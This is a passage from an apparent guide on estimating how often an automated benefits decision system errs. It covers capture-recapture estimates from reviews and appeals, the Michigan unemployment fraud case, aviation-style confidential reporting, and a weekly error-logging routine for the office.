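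The method assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an error on one list is no more or less likely than any other to be on the other list. Nobody appeals against a wrongful approval, but that alone does not bias the estimate if review is equally likely to find every kind of error. Say that 150 of the 500 errors are wrongful refusals, and 40 of those lead to appeals. Review finds a tenth of all errors, or 50, including about four of the 40 that lead to appeals, so the estimate is still 50 × 40 ÷ 4 = 500.

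As with two reviewers, the estimate is too low when both methods favor the same errors. Suppose 100 of the 500 are obvious, such as a payslip with a misplaced decimal point, and the other 400 are subtle:

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Found by review | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Found by appeals | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Expected on both lists | 7.2 | 0.8 | 8 |

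The formula now gives 50 × 40 / 8 = 250, half the true number. This kind of dependence is probably more common, because a caseworker can often see in the file the same mistakes that a family can explain in an appeal. The estimate of 500 would then be closer to a minimum than to a best guess.

Dependence in the other direction makes the estimate too high. If caseworkers correct a wrongful refusal before the letter goes out, the family has nothing to appeal. If that happens with three of the four errors on both lists, appeals reveal only 37 errors, one of them on both lists, and the formula gives 1,850. The analyst should therefore use reviews of decisions that have already taken effect. Caseworkers can still correct those cases afterward, as long as the analyst counts any appeal that was already on its way.

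Appeals can also be too few to show how accurate a system is. Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system decide fraud cases by itself between 2013 and 2015. The agency later reviewed 22,427 of those decisions and found that 93% were wrong. Some people had never seen the accusation because the notice went to an online account they no longer checked. An office that relied on appeals would have thought the system was doing well.

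### A reporting routine for the office

Aviation offers a model for getting people to report safety problems. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, controllers and others. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within 10 days, though not for accidents or crimes. The reports can show that a problem exists, but not how often it occurs, because they are voluntary.

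The benefits office could borrow the protection from blame and avoid depending on volunteers:

1. Have the software open a record whenever someone changes the system's result. Nobody then has to decide whether a correction deserves a report.
2. Ask the caseworker what the result was, what it should have been and how they noticed. Leave the cause and the seriousness to the analyst.
3. Save the input, the output, the date and the model version with each record, as far as the contract allows.
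4. Have the analyst read the records every week and look for repeated faults and differences between groups.
5. Agree in advance on what needs a call to the provider the same day, such as a wrongly stopped payment or the same fault in three files.
6. Tell affected people what the office knows at once, and send the details when the investigation ends.

Spending two minutes on each of the 86 errors would cost $172 a month, at about $1 a minute for a caseworker's time. Applicants could obtain the records and sue, but the same records would help the office correct other families' cases before they reached a court.

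Reporting an error to the provider is worthwhile even when it looks like a fluke. A fault that affects one application in 10,000 appears about once a month in this office. If 50 offices of the same size use the system and report the fault each time, the provider could receive about 50 examples a month and find the cause.

The office can use its planted errors to test its incident logging. If reviewers stop 50 planted errors over several months and only 30 appear in the incident log, about 40% of the errors they catch go unrecorded. The analyst should look for the reason before blaming anyone, since the software may be failing to open records when a caseworker uses a particular screen.

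Managers also need to know that a good reporting routine will increase the number of recorded errors at first. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson found more recorded medication errors in hospital units whose nurse managers were open about mistakes, apparently because nurses there were more willing to discuss them. If the benefits office's log grows from 20 errors a month to 80 after the change, a director who mistakes the log for the error rate will think the system is making four times as many errors. The monthly random sample can show whether the error rate has actually risen.
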